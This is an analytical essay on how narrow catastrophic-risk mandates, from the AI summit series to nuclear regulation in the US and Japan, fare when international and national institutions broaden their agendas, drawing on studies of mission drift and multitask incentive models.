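# How narrow catastrophic risk mandates survive when international institutions broaden their agendas

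## Narrow risk mandates and the signs that one survives

At the first intergovernmental AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The fourth summit met in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven headings, including access to AI resources, economic growth and skills. A commentator for the Center for European Policy Analysis pointed out that the words "risk" and "safety" appear nowhere in it.

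The two declarations alone are not enough to tell whether governments had dropped the duty they took on at Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration also has passages on development and the digital divide, and the New Delhi one has a short passage on secure and trusted AI, so they differ in emphasis. Researchers and officials could also continue the safety work that began in 2023, whatever a later host put in a declaration. The same question arose much earlier in other fields. Nuclear inspectors share an agency with people who help countries build reactors, and outbreak teams share one with every other branch of public health. Answering the question requires a definition of the duty and some idea of what outsiders would see if it were lost.

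### What counts as drift

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that governments have given an institution in a treaty, statute, resolution or declaration. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, roughly as an instruction to the UN Secretariat or another implementing body. That definition fits the AI summits badly, because the governments at Bletchley made promises to one another and instructed no standing organization. But the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) does give the meeting a purpose, which was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. This is a mandate of the weakest kind, but later hosts could still keep it or drop it.

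A narrow catastrophic risk mandate is a duty to prevent or limit one kind of rare, very large harm, such as the diversion of nuclear material to weapons or the loss of human control over advanced AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test AI models, had something close to one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, quotes the institute's task as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

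A promotional mandate is a duty to spread, develop or finance the use of a technology. Some institutions hold one alongside a risk mandate. The mission statement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes both helping member states use nuclear science, including for electricity, and carrying out inspections to verify that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Some people who design institutions for AI support this combination. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, treats access and benefit-sharing as a key part of the "dual mandate" of any international AI agency.

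Mission drift occurs when an institution shifts effort, money or authority away from its original duty. Adding tasks is not drift if the original duty keeps all three. Scholars often use the looser term "mission creep", which *Global Governance Unbound?* (2024), a working paper on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines as the addition of new areas of competence. The paper distinguishes this from three other kinds of growth, in which international organizations gain members, gain authority over states, or become more numerous. Its analysis of 3,571 working papers by IMF staff from 2004 to 2018 found that research had spread moderately into subjects such as climate change and gender equality, at the expense of work on the Fund's core business, macroeconomic stability and short-term balance-of-payments problems. This meets the strict definition of drift, at least in research, but working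 papers are a weaker guide to what the Fund would do in a currency crisis than to what its economists study.

An institution can also grow without taking resources from its old duty, by giving the new task its own money and staff and leaving the existing unit alone. Whether it has done so depends mostly on its budget. The recent pattern at the UN is not encouraging. In 2024, more than 15% of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", and such resolutions were over four times as common as in 2000. Unless managers find savings, the resources for these activities must come from other tasks.

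An institution may also stop work because it has finished, as when a body set up to destroy a stockpile has destroyed all of it. The UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) asked the Secretary-General to identify by the end of December 2026 which mandates are inactive, duplicative or fully implemented. Few narrow catastrophic risk mandates could honestly be listed as fully implemented. As long as states hold enriched uranium, somebody could divert it, so anyone who claims that the duty to guard against diversion is no longer needed has to show that the hazard is gone.

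Correction is the hardest of these to tell from drift, because the two can happen at once. A mandate may have been too narrow from the start, leaving out harms or countries that belonged in it, as defenders of a broader AI agenda argue about Bletchley. The IMF has had a legal version of this dispute. *From Macro to Micro to "Mission-Creep"* defends the Fund's growing concern with the structural foundations of financial stability as something its founders foresaw and its articles allow. That may well be right, and core research may still have shrunk in later years. Calling a change drift means only that the old work lost something. It leaves open whether the institution was entitled to do the new work and whether the new work was worth that loss.

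### Five signs of survival

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University (UNU), advises policymakers to judge an international organization by its meetings and activities, compared with its own past, and to pay less attention to talk of crisis. The brief sorts organizations into four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The comparison with an organization's own past is useful here, but an organization can be full of life while one of its duties withers. UNU's full text of the brief partly meets this by applying the four states to subagencies as well. For a narrow risk mandate the unit has to be smaller still, the single duty, and there are five things to look for:

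- the duty stays in the governing text;
- it has reserved money and staff;
- the institution can carry it out independently;
- decision-makers give it their time;
- it changes what states or firms do.

The easiest check is whether the mandate still appears in the institution's texts, but it is also the easiest to pass. UN mandates continue by default. United Nations reviewers found that more than 85% of active mandates have no instructions on review or termination, and about 50 citations in budget documents refer to mandates that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals. A duty can stay in a charter for decades because nobody deletes it. In a summit series, however, each host negotiates a new declaration and nothing carries over unless someone includes it, so a mandate's omission from a declaration is more meaningful than its survival in a charter.

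An organization can take staff off a duty without changing its charter, but its budgets, staffing tables and vacancy notices show where its money and staff go. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) collected 630,500 job postings from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024, because postings show what an organization's staff actually work on, while its charter records what states designed it to do. Organizations expanded into climate change and AI only when their most powerful member state made those subjects a priority, and pulled back when that state's interest shifted. For instance, organizations dominated by the United States paid less attention to climate after Donald Trump's election in 2016.

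If an agency's budget doubles while its safety unit's share falls from 40% to 25%, the unit's funding still grows by a quarter. Whether that is enough depends on how much the unit has to monitor. If the number of dangerous sites has also doubled, inspectors have less money for each site than before. It also matters who can take the money away. Ring-fencing means reserving money, staff or authority for one task so that other tasks cannot draw on it. Donors can do this from outside by earmarking, which restricts a voluntary gift to a chosen purpose. About 80% of the UN system's funds in 2023 were voluntary, and donors earmarked over 85% of that. The UN reviewers object that earmarking limits managers' discretion, but that limit may protect an unfashionable safety duty until the donor loses interest. Assessed contributions, which member states owe under an agreed scale, should be more predictable.

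Independence means that the people who hold the duty can inspect, test, publish or refuse without asking permission from colleagues who promote the technology or from the government under examination. Rules on appointments, access and publication give some indication of independence, but a case in which staff published a conclusion that a powerful member disliked is much better evidence. Some statistical evidence also links autonomy to whether an organization stays active. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organizations since 1950 and found around 52% alive and functioning, around 10% essentially dead and nearly 38% "zombies", which endure without being truly active. Organizations whose secretariats could attract talented staff and act autonomously were more likely to be alive and functioning. This is an association, and the cause could also run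 the other way, since talented people avoid working for inactive organizations.

A place on the agenda is weak evidence that decision-makers care. The General Assembly's agenda in 2024 had 371 recurring items and sub-items, about 215 of them annual, and roughly one in five of the annual ones led to no resolution or decision. Better evidence is which officials attend, how senior they are, and whether they decide anything. A mandate can survive quiet years. Gray argues that continued meetings can preserve legal authority and institutional memory until politics change, and the UN reviewers also think that repeated discussion can build consensus. It is a bad sign, however, when safety staff ask for a decision and cannot get one.

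The last sign, which the others serve, is a change in what states or firms do. A government opens a site to inspectors, an airline changes a procedure, or a company holds back a model until it has fixed a fault, and the record shows that the institution's work was the reason. This is the hardest sign to establish, because some states and firms would have acted anyway, and lists of achievements tend not to establish it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), written before the third summit met in Paris, credits the series with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, voluntary commitments from leading companies, an international scientific report and the inspiration for national AI safety institutes. These are real outputs, but the commitments count as an effect only as far as companies behave differently because of them.

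### An agency that survives on paper

In a hypothetical case, forty governments create an International Dam Safety Agency by treaty to prevent the collapse of large dams upstream of foreign cities, and they give it 60 inspectors. Ten years later they add a second task, helping poorer members plan and finance new dams. The wording of the treaty's article on inspection does not change.

By its twentieth year, the agency holds more meetings than ever and employs 300 people, 14 of whom inspect dams. The inspectors' budget comes from a common pool, and in a tight year the director spends it on feasibility studies. The projects division must now sign off on each inspection, though it has often arranged the loan for the dam being inspected. At the annual conference, ministers spend two days on finance and "take note" of the safety report in the last half hour. No owner has lowered a reservoir on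 the agency's advice for eight years. The agency would appear to be thriving if judged by its total activity, but its dam safety duty, though still in the text of the mandate, has failed on money and staff, independence, attention and effect.

No dam has collapsed either, as the director mentions in every speech, but that is weak evidence of good inspection. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic collapse is 1% a year with good inspection and 2% with neglect. The chance of twenty years without a collapse is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, with good inspection, and 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, with neglect. The clean record is only 1.2 times as likely with good inspection as with neglect, and it would take about 227 years without a collapse to make it ten times as likely. These numbers are made up, but the same problem arises with any disaster this rare, which is why indirect signs are needed.

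### The institutions and the limits of comparing them

The longest records come from nuclear power, health and aviation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The IAEA provides technical assistance and also runs safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The World Health Organization handles outbreaks as one job among many. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well states apply them. For some weapons, governments chose a separate convention, and separate forums for AI safety appeared in late 2026. Moving an issue this way, because the old institution no longer serves the states that care about it, is called forum shifting.

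The AI summits have a much shorter record. Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed the one at Bletchley Park. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) gives 21 and 22 June 2027 as the dates of the fifth summit. The national AI safety institutes and the scientific report that grew out of the early summits exist separately from them, so a duty that fades from the summit declarations might persist there.

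These cases are few and famous. Morse (2025), in another UNU brief, warns that policymakers rely on a small number of high-profile models, usually the IAEA for AI, and overlook differences in political context, in the kind of cooperation involved and in what states stand to gain. Famous institutions are also more likely to be ones that survived. If barely half of international economic organizations are functioning, a sample of famous institutions will make mandates look more durable than they are, and an arrangement that seems to have protected a duty in one of them may have failed in bodies that few people remember.

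Some of the clearest evidence comes from national agencies. A legislature can split an agency in two, fund both halves and compel firms to obey the safety half. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission by statute, but IAEA member states would have to negotiate the same change among themselves, and some of them value the agency chiefly for its technical help.

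## Why agendas broaden and how that weakens safety work

Members that value an agency mainly for its technical help will usually ask it for more. Suppose that 30 of the 40 governments in the dam agency have no foreign dam upstream of their cities. Inspection doesn't benefit them directly, but help with their own dams would. They can outvote the other ten members to get more of that help without wanting to weaken inspection.

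However, majority support is not always enough to get a subject on the agenda. Liu's study of job postings also drew on interviews with 14 staff members of international organizations. A former senior official of the Caribbean Development Bank told Liu that many member states and the bank's own staff wanted more projects with private business, but Canada was not interested and supporters found it very hard to get the subject on the agenda. Canada did care about gender issues, and the bank's work on those grew.

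Powerful states sometimes push for a narrower agenda. The Biden administration supported international cooperation on climate change, yet in 2023 a senior US Treasury official, Jay Shambaugh, said that the IMF should not be expert in it. Two years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the Fund's core work. The United States, the Fund's most powerful member, objected under both Biden and Trump, so others were probably doing much of the broadening.

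Donors can broaden an agenda by funding work they like, and the host of a summit can broaden it by choosing the topics and drafting the declaration. Staff also have their own reasons to broaden it. At the International Labour Organization, a senior official was enthusiastic about climate change because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". A former IMF official said that the Fund's leadership always needed to be relevant. The officials feared that governments would stop caring about an organization that did only its old work, though neither remark shows hostility to that work.

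### What organizations hire people to do

Liu argues that senior staff want secure jobs and important work, and that both depend on the attention of the organization's most powerful member (the lead state). They therefore watch what the lead state cares about and assign people to work on it, often before anyone tells them to.

Charters change too slowly to show how agendas shift, so Liu used job postings instead. Education has been in the formal mandate of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, since its foundation, but the share of its job postings that concern education has fallen. Liu labelled 3,106 postings by hand, trained a language model on them, and used the model to sort all 630,500 postings into 27 subjects. Each posting is split equally among its subjects, so one about agriculture, development and trade counts as one third of each. An organization's score for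 a subject is the average across its postings, so a score of 0.18 for transport means that its postings are, on average, 18% about transport.

When one subject's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, even if the organization is growing fast enough to keep every old post. But Liu argues that at least some of the new work must have displaced old work, because staff numbers in UN organizations grow by only about 3% a year, much less than the shifts in subject. One IMF interviewee described such displacement, saying that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" and that the Fund had stopped hiring traditional macroeconomists.

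The main test uses the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suddenly made AI a pressing subject for governments. Liu treated the largest economy in each organization as its lead state, and used speeches at the UN General Assembly to judge whether that state had begun to pay more attention to AI. The comparison group was 24 organizations with little reason to work on AI, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources. In organizations whose lead state had become more interested in AI, the share of work on AI and telecommunications grew by about 23.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The share did not change significantly where the lead state's interest had not risen.

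A second test, around the 2015 climate negotiations, gave a similar result. Organizations outside the climate field whose lead state had become more interested in climate raised their climate share by 27.5 points, which Liu translates into about 121 extra climate hires at each of 43 organizations. Most of the climate jobs at these organizations were mid-level or senior, and most were for medium or long terms, so the hiring was more than symbolic. The evidence for a retreat after Donald Trump's election in 2016 is weaker. US-led development organizations cut their climate share by about 26 points in the following year, but the fall across all US-led organizations was 8.6 points and not statistically significant at the 95% level.

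Liu also tested whether donors' money came first, in which case earmarked gifts for climate work should predict more climate hiring in later years. Across 90 organizations, the gifts did not predict more climate hiring one, two or three years later, and one of the four main estimates was significantly negative. This fits the idea that staff move first and hope for money later. If climate earmarks do not reliably move staff to climate work, safety earmarks may not reliably keep staff on safety work unless donors tie them to particular posts.

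There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. Job postings describe new hires and miss layoffs, although Liu shows that the whole workforce follows with only a short lag. Very few postings concerned AI itself, so the test combines AI with telecommunications, and much of the measured growth may be ordinary digital policy. The speeches also weren't enough to classify the lead states. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI at the UN, but Liu judged that none of them was giving priority to general multilateral governance of it and moved them to the uninterested group. That choice matters a lot because the United States is the largest economy in so many organizations. Several of the organizations that expanded are European, and the European Union was writing its own AI law at the time, though the result holds when Liu leaves out the European Commission.

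The postings are also of limited use for studying a single safety duty. About 60% of the work in the IAEA's postings concerned energy, and the rest covered subjects such as health, the environment and agriculture. The 27 subjects do not separate safeguards inspectors from engineers who help countries plan reactors, so the energy share could have stayed the same even if the number of inspectors had doubled or halved.

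Still, if the main finding is right, a narrow risk mandate depends heavily on whether the lead state still worries about the risk. Staff would begin to move away from work on that risk soon after the state stopped worrying, even if nobody amended the charter.

### Expansion that no state asked for

An older school of thought gives staff a more independent role. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argued that these organizations are bureaucracies with power of their own. People defer to them because they apply impersonal rules and know things that others do not. Member states write the mission, but it is usually vague, as their later book *Rules for the World* (2004) stressed, and staff have to turn it into procedures and daily work. In doing so, staff form their own views of good policy.

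On this account, an agenda can grow because an organization sincerely tries to do its original job. Barnett and Finnemore give the example of police training. A professional police force is of little use without courts, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so an organization that set out to train police officers ends up reforming a legal system. The dam agency could broaden in a similar way. Its inspectors find that operators are badly trained, so it offers courses. Through the courses it learns that the national dam law is weak, so it sends legal advisers, and soon it is helping to plan the next dam because a well-planned dam is safer. Each step has a safety reason, and the director may be right about every one, but the agency has still acquired a second line of business.

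Barnett and Finnemore did not think that staff always want their organization to grow. They pointed out that many officials at the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had opposed the recent expansion of those bodies, which is hard to explain if bureaucrats simply want larger budgets. They presented their claims as tendencies, and their evidence came from case studies, which show that staff can pursue their own agenda but give little idea of how often they do. Liu's data cover far more organizations and are hard to explain by staff beliefs alone. The Asian Development Bank has rebranded itself as a climate bank, while the Islamic Development Bank pays less attention to climate, although the two have similar mandates and face the same global warming.

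Bioethics is a harder case for Liu. No UN agency had a mandate for it, and UNESCO had no relevant expertise, according to the political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet, interviewed in *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020). *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics* (Littoz-Monnet, 2017) traces how UNESCO entered the field anyway. Federico Mayor, a biochemist who was then UNESCO's Director-General, worried about attempts to patent the human genome. In 1993 UNESCO set up a committee of 36 experts, including several Nobel laureates, to prepare an international text on the subject. Officials described bioethics as a matter of human rights, which were already in UNESCO's constitution. UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997, and by 2003 the ethics of science and technology was one of its five priorities.

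The committee looked more independent than it was. The Director-General chose its members from government nominees and prepared its agendas. An official told Littoz-Monnet that the experts' standing had made the declaration possible even though member states showed little interest in international standards. The World Health Organization later built up its own ethics work more cheaply by relying on national ethics committees and university centres.

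The interview describes three tactics behind such moves. Officials act as if the new subject had always been theirs, present it as technical, and bring in outside experts to vouch for the work. None of this requires an open decision by member states. A related article, *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* (2017), adds that staff can do this only when states are not deadlocked over the subject, so a determined opponent would presumably have stopped UNESCO.

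Both accounts can be mostly right. Liu measures large movements of staff, which seem to need a powerful state's interest, while a committee of outside experts and a small office would hardly show up in a study of job postings. A small subject may take few resources from a safety duty at first, but it can take more later if a new director makes it one of five priorities and leaves the safety duty off the list.

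### How a second goal draws effort from the first

An agency that takes on promotion could hire people to do it and leave its inspectors alone, so a broader agenda need not weaken the original duty. The standard explanation of why it often does comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them well. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend their time on whatever the tests covered, at the expense of curiosity and clear writing.

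In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, listed together as t, at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only noisy measures of the result, with expected values μ(t), and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of each measure. The worker then chooses t to maximize total expected bonuses minus personal cost, αμ(t) − C(t). A task that hardly affects the measures earns almost no bonus but takes effort that could earn one elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a bonus for one task becomes less desirable as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure, and that the best contract may have no bonus at all.

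No government pays the head of a UN agency by the reactor. But praise, promotions, budgets and invitations all work somewhat like a bonus, and they go more readily to people with something to show. A simple example with two tasks shows what follows. An agency chooses safety effort s and promotion effort p. Its gain is s + βp, where β is the credit for a unit of promotion when a unit of safety earns 1. Its cost is

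½s² + ½p² + γsp.

The last term describes how the two tasks affect each other. When γ is positive they compete, because they need the same engineers or the same hours of the director's day. When γ is negative, work on one makes the other easier. The agency adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the gain, which gives two conditions:

s = 1 − γp and p = β − γs.

Solving them together gives

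s = (1 − γβ)/(1 − γ²) and p = (β − γ)/(1 − γ²).

The table shows the results for competing tasks (γ = 0.5) and for tasks that help each other (γ = −0.5).

| Credit for promotion, β | Safety effort, competing tasks | Promotion effort, competing tasks | Total effort, competing tasks | Safety effort, helpful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 7/3 |
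| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8/3 |

When the tasks compete, safety effort falls from 1 to 0 as the credit for promotion rises from 0.5 to 2. The credit for safety is the same in the last row as in the first, so safety effort falls only because promotion has become more rewarding. Total effort doubles, so an observer who judged the agency by how busy it was would report a great improvement.

If a separate unit works only on safety, at a cost of ½s², it chooses s = 1 regardless of β. This is the basic case for a separate regulator. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that, within a firm, an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and should make only one person responsible for each task.

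However, the separate unit keeps s at 1 only because it still gets full credit for safety in this example. If governments notice only half of what it achieves, safety earns 0.5 and the unit chooses s = 0.5. That is half of what the unit did before, though still more than the combined agency, which at β = 1 would then do no safety work. Separation removes the competition for effort inside the agency, but it does not make governments better at noticing good safety work or more willing to pay for it.

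The example also shows that safety can be protected by reducing the reward for competing work. Lowering β from 1.5 to 0.5 brings safety effort from 1/3 back to 1, even if safety is measured no better than before. Holmstrom and Milgrom regarded limits on competing activities as a substitute for rewards, most useful where performance is hard to judge. An agency could forbid its inspectors to work on loans, or stop counting loans when it decides whom to promote.

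The last column weakens the case for separation. When the tasks help each other, more credit for promotion raises safety effort. Engineers who help to design a dam may learn where it is weak, and a government that receives help may be more willing to let inspectors in. At β = 1 the combined agency chooses s = 2 and a separate unit would choose only 1, so separation would halve safety effort here, although it increased safety effort when the tasks competed. Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's own results assume that workers' costs depend on their total effort, which makes tasks compete. Their model is therefore useful for predicting the effects of competition, but it cannot show that safety and promotion compete in any particular agency.

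### The trouble with quiet years

Preventing rare disasters is a particularly bad task to hold under such a system, because success means that nothing happens. In the made-up dam agency example, the risk of disaster is 1% a year with good inspection and 2% with neglect, so the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% with good inspection and 82% with neglect. A minister who initially thought good inspection and neglect were equally likely should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance of good inspection at about 52.5%, up from 50%.

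The incentives are even worse for a director with a five-year term. The chance of a disaster during the term is about 4.9% with good inspection and 9.6% with neglect, so neglect raises the director's chance of being in office when disaster comes by less than five percentage points. It also frees money for projects that are certain to produce ribbon-cuttings within the five years. Nearly doubling the risk is very serious for the people who live below the dams, but it adds only a modest risk to the director's career, and a successor may bear the consequences.

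The obvious remedy is to measure something that happens more often, such as the number of inspections or the share of sites that pass. This can help, but officials may then try to improve the measure rather than safety. In an extreme case from the debate on teachers' pay, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Barnett and Finnemore describe a less dishonest example in UN missions to countries recovering from war. Elections became a sign that a mission had succeeded, and officials held them even when evidence suggested that it was too early. An inspectorate that must report a number every year likewise has a reason to choose easy sites.

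Quiet years can also change what staff regard as safe. Barnett and Finnemore took the idea of the "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Staff bend a rule once, after careful thought, and nothing bad happens, so they bend it again with less thought. After enough staff turnover, nobody remembers that the practice once looked dangerous. Barnett and Finnemore give the example of the UN refugee agency, which many observers say gradually lowered its barriers to sending refugees home. They knew of no study of this process inside international organizations, so it is plausible there but not established. It would fit a safety body with a second goal very well, because somebody is always waiting for a project to go ahead and each exception lets it proceed.

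Outside pressure normally corrects habits like these, as when a firm that makes bad products loses customers. Barnett and Finnemore argued that an organization whose success is hard to measure can be shielded from such feedback, and that its staff may then develop a view of the world that leaves out information they need. Their argument was about international organizations in general, but it applies especially to a duty whose failures may come once in fifty years.

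### What American agencies add

US federal agencies offer more evidence on these questions than international organizations do, because there are many of them and Congress often gives one agency several jobs. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber applied the economists' reasoning to these agencies, all of which must pursue several goals at once. His central claim, which Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes, is that an agency will regularly fall short on a goal when progress towards it is hard to measure and it conflicts with another goal whose results are easier to see. Success on hard-to-measure goals brings few rewards because there is little information about them.

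A goal may still do well enough if it meets only one of these conditions, being hard to measure or competing with other goals. *Government Executive* singled out land management agencies, where the trade-offs are especially hard to reconcile. A forest agency can count the timber it sells each year, but it will struggle to prove that a species survived because of its work. In the example above, Biber's warning applies when safety earns little credit and γ is positive. Success at preventing rare disasters is hard to measure almost by definition, but whether prevention competes with the second task depends on what that task is.

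Biber applies a theory to agencies' legal duties, while the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan studied performance across a broad set of agencies. His *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programs performed worse. The number of programs seems to have mattered largely because agencies with more programs were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people at the same time. An agency with ten programs for ten different groups may therefore perform better than one with two programs that support and restrain the same firms.

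An international agency that advises a government on its reactors and also inspects them is in this position. So is one that asks a health ministry to report an outbreak promptly while running programs with the same officials. The resemblance to federal agencies is only partial, because an international agency has to keep many governments content rather than answer to one. It is also hard to learn much from comparing measured performance when a duty shows its results so rarely. The link between more programs and worse performance could arise partly because Congress gives complicated problems to agencies that already have many programs.

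In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker understands what earns a reward and responds to it. Carrigan, by contrast, found that staff in agencies with conflicting relationships were less certain how their work connected to the organization's goals and priorities, which helps to explain why these agencies were less likely to achieve them. The two problems call for different remedies. A reserved budget will stop a director from moving inspectors to another task, but an inspector still will not know what to do when a strict report would wreck a colleague's project. The agency also needs a clear rule about which goal comes first.

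Clear priorities also have drawbacks. Carrigan warns that ranking an agency's goals, or separating its conflicting missions internally, can lead staff to neglect a goal or fail to coordinate. In the *Administrative Law Review*, Lee, a law professor at the University of Southern California, similarly criticizes the idea that each agency should concentrate on a core mission. Lee argues that an agency that ranks its own tasks will pay selective attention to its problems, and that having Congress set the priorities beforehand, by assigning tasks to different agencies, also has significant drawbacks. Defenders of a narrow risk mandate may want selective attention if safety ranks first, but an agency left to choose its own core mission might choose promotion instead.

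After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the collapse of the US housing market, policymakers reorganized the responsible agencies to give each a sharper focus. Carrigan's strongest challenge to this kind of separation is a mathematical model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). Carrigan agrees that uncertainty about priorities does harm when one agency has competing missions, but one agency can still do better than two when the tasks behind those missions need coordination. Coordination also becomes more important when the uncertainty does more damage, so the worst conflicts between missions are not necessarily the easiest to resolve by splitting an agency.

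This result is theoretical and depends on how interdependent the tasks are, but it explains why a list of scandals cannot settle the matter. Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*, which the Cato Institute reviewed, examines three regulators with several duties: the US offshore oil regulator, the Federal Reserve and Japan's former nuclear safety agency. All three are well known because people believe they failed. No one investigates agencies that combined such duties and avoided a disaster, or separate regulators that missed something their former colleagues could have told them.

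Anyone who proposes to split an agency has to find out what its safety staff learn from colleagues who promote the industry, and whether they would still learn it if they worked in a separate agency. Safety and growth may support each other more in aviation than elsewhere, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. In 1974, Congress decided to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's two tasks, promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

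## Separating safety regulators from promoters

A government that fully separates safety regulation from promotion gives the safety body its own head, staff and budget, and a statute that does not require it to help the industry grow. Many governments instead put safety in a separate division under a director who also oversees promotion and can overrule the safety inspectors or spend the division's money elsewhere.

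Even under the fullest separation, the regulator and the promoter answer to the same president or prime minister and the same legislature, hire from the same small pool of engineers, and deal with the same firms. Separation should prevent an official responsible for an industry's growth from suppressing a safety finding or diverting money from safety work. It offers much less protection against a president who wants more reactors or a company that hides a fault.

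The clearest splits have been national, because a single legislature or minister could order them.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power plants. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which still made nuclear weapons, to encourage these companies and protect the public from radiation. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls these three roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that took over the AEC's safety work, and so had some reason to favour separating the roles, but also credits the AEC with 20 years of conscientious regulation.

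The AEC's leaders cared about safety, if only because an accident could have destroyed the young industry, but they also worried that strict rules would drive companies away. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. The utilities would still need a second licence to operate the reactor, so the AEC could justify the permit on the grounds that the hard safety questions would be settled later.

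By the mid-1960s, power reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, which made the emergency cooling system crucial. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to study the loss of coolant. But it also diverted money from this and other safety research to the breeder program, over the complaints of its own regulatory staff and the advisory committee.

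In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many other ways, so the tests did not show that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The same few commissioners controlled the safety findings, the safety funding and the breeder program, which bad news might have hurt.

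James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, told the industry in October 1971 that the agency should act as a "referee serving the public interest". This pleased many environmentalists, but disputes over reactor safety and nuclear waste continued, and critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The push that finally split the AEC came partly from people who wanted more reactors. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up.

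The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It moved the AEC's research and weapons work to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five members, no more than three from one party, who serve staggered five-year terms. Under the Act, the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. However, the president picks the chairman and can take away that role at any time.

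Congress kept some ties between the two sides. The NRC got its own research office, but other federal agencies had to sell it research services on request and give its staff access to their facilities. This partly answers Carrigan's objection that a split can stop people from sharing what they know. In the Act, Congress also called for adequate resources for both agencies but did not reserve any money for safety.

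The NRC began work in January 1975 with much the same staff and tasks as the AEC's regulators, but it now made the final decisions on safety. Four years later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the signs, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC had overlooked important information even though it had no duty to promote nuclear power. It responded by setting up an office to analyse operating data and stationing at least two inspectors at each plant site.

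### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament then set up its first independent inquiry. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) had ten members, including scientists, doctors, lawyers and a local resident, and held 900 hours of hearings.

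The inquiry concluded that the disaster could and should have been avoided. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reported its finding of long-standing collusion between regulators and industry. The inquiry described the relationship between the safety agency and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the firms it is supposed to control. The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all power. Regulators had told utilities they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification for this.

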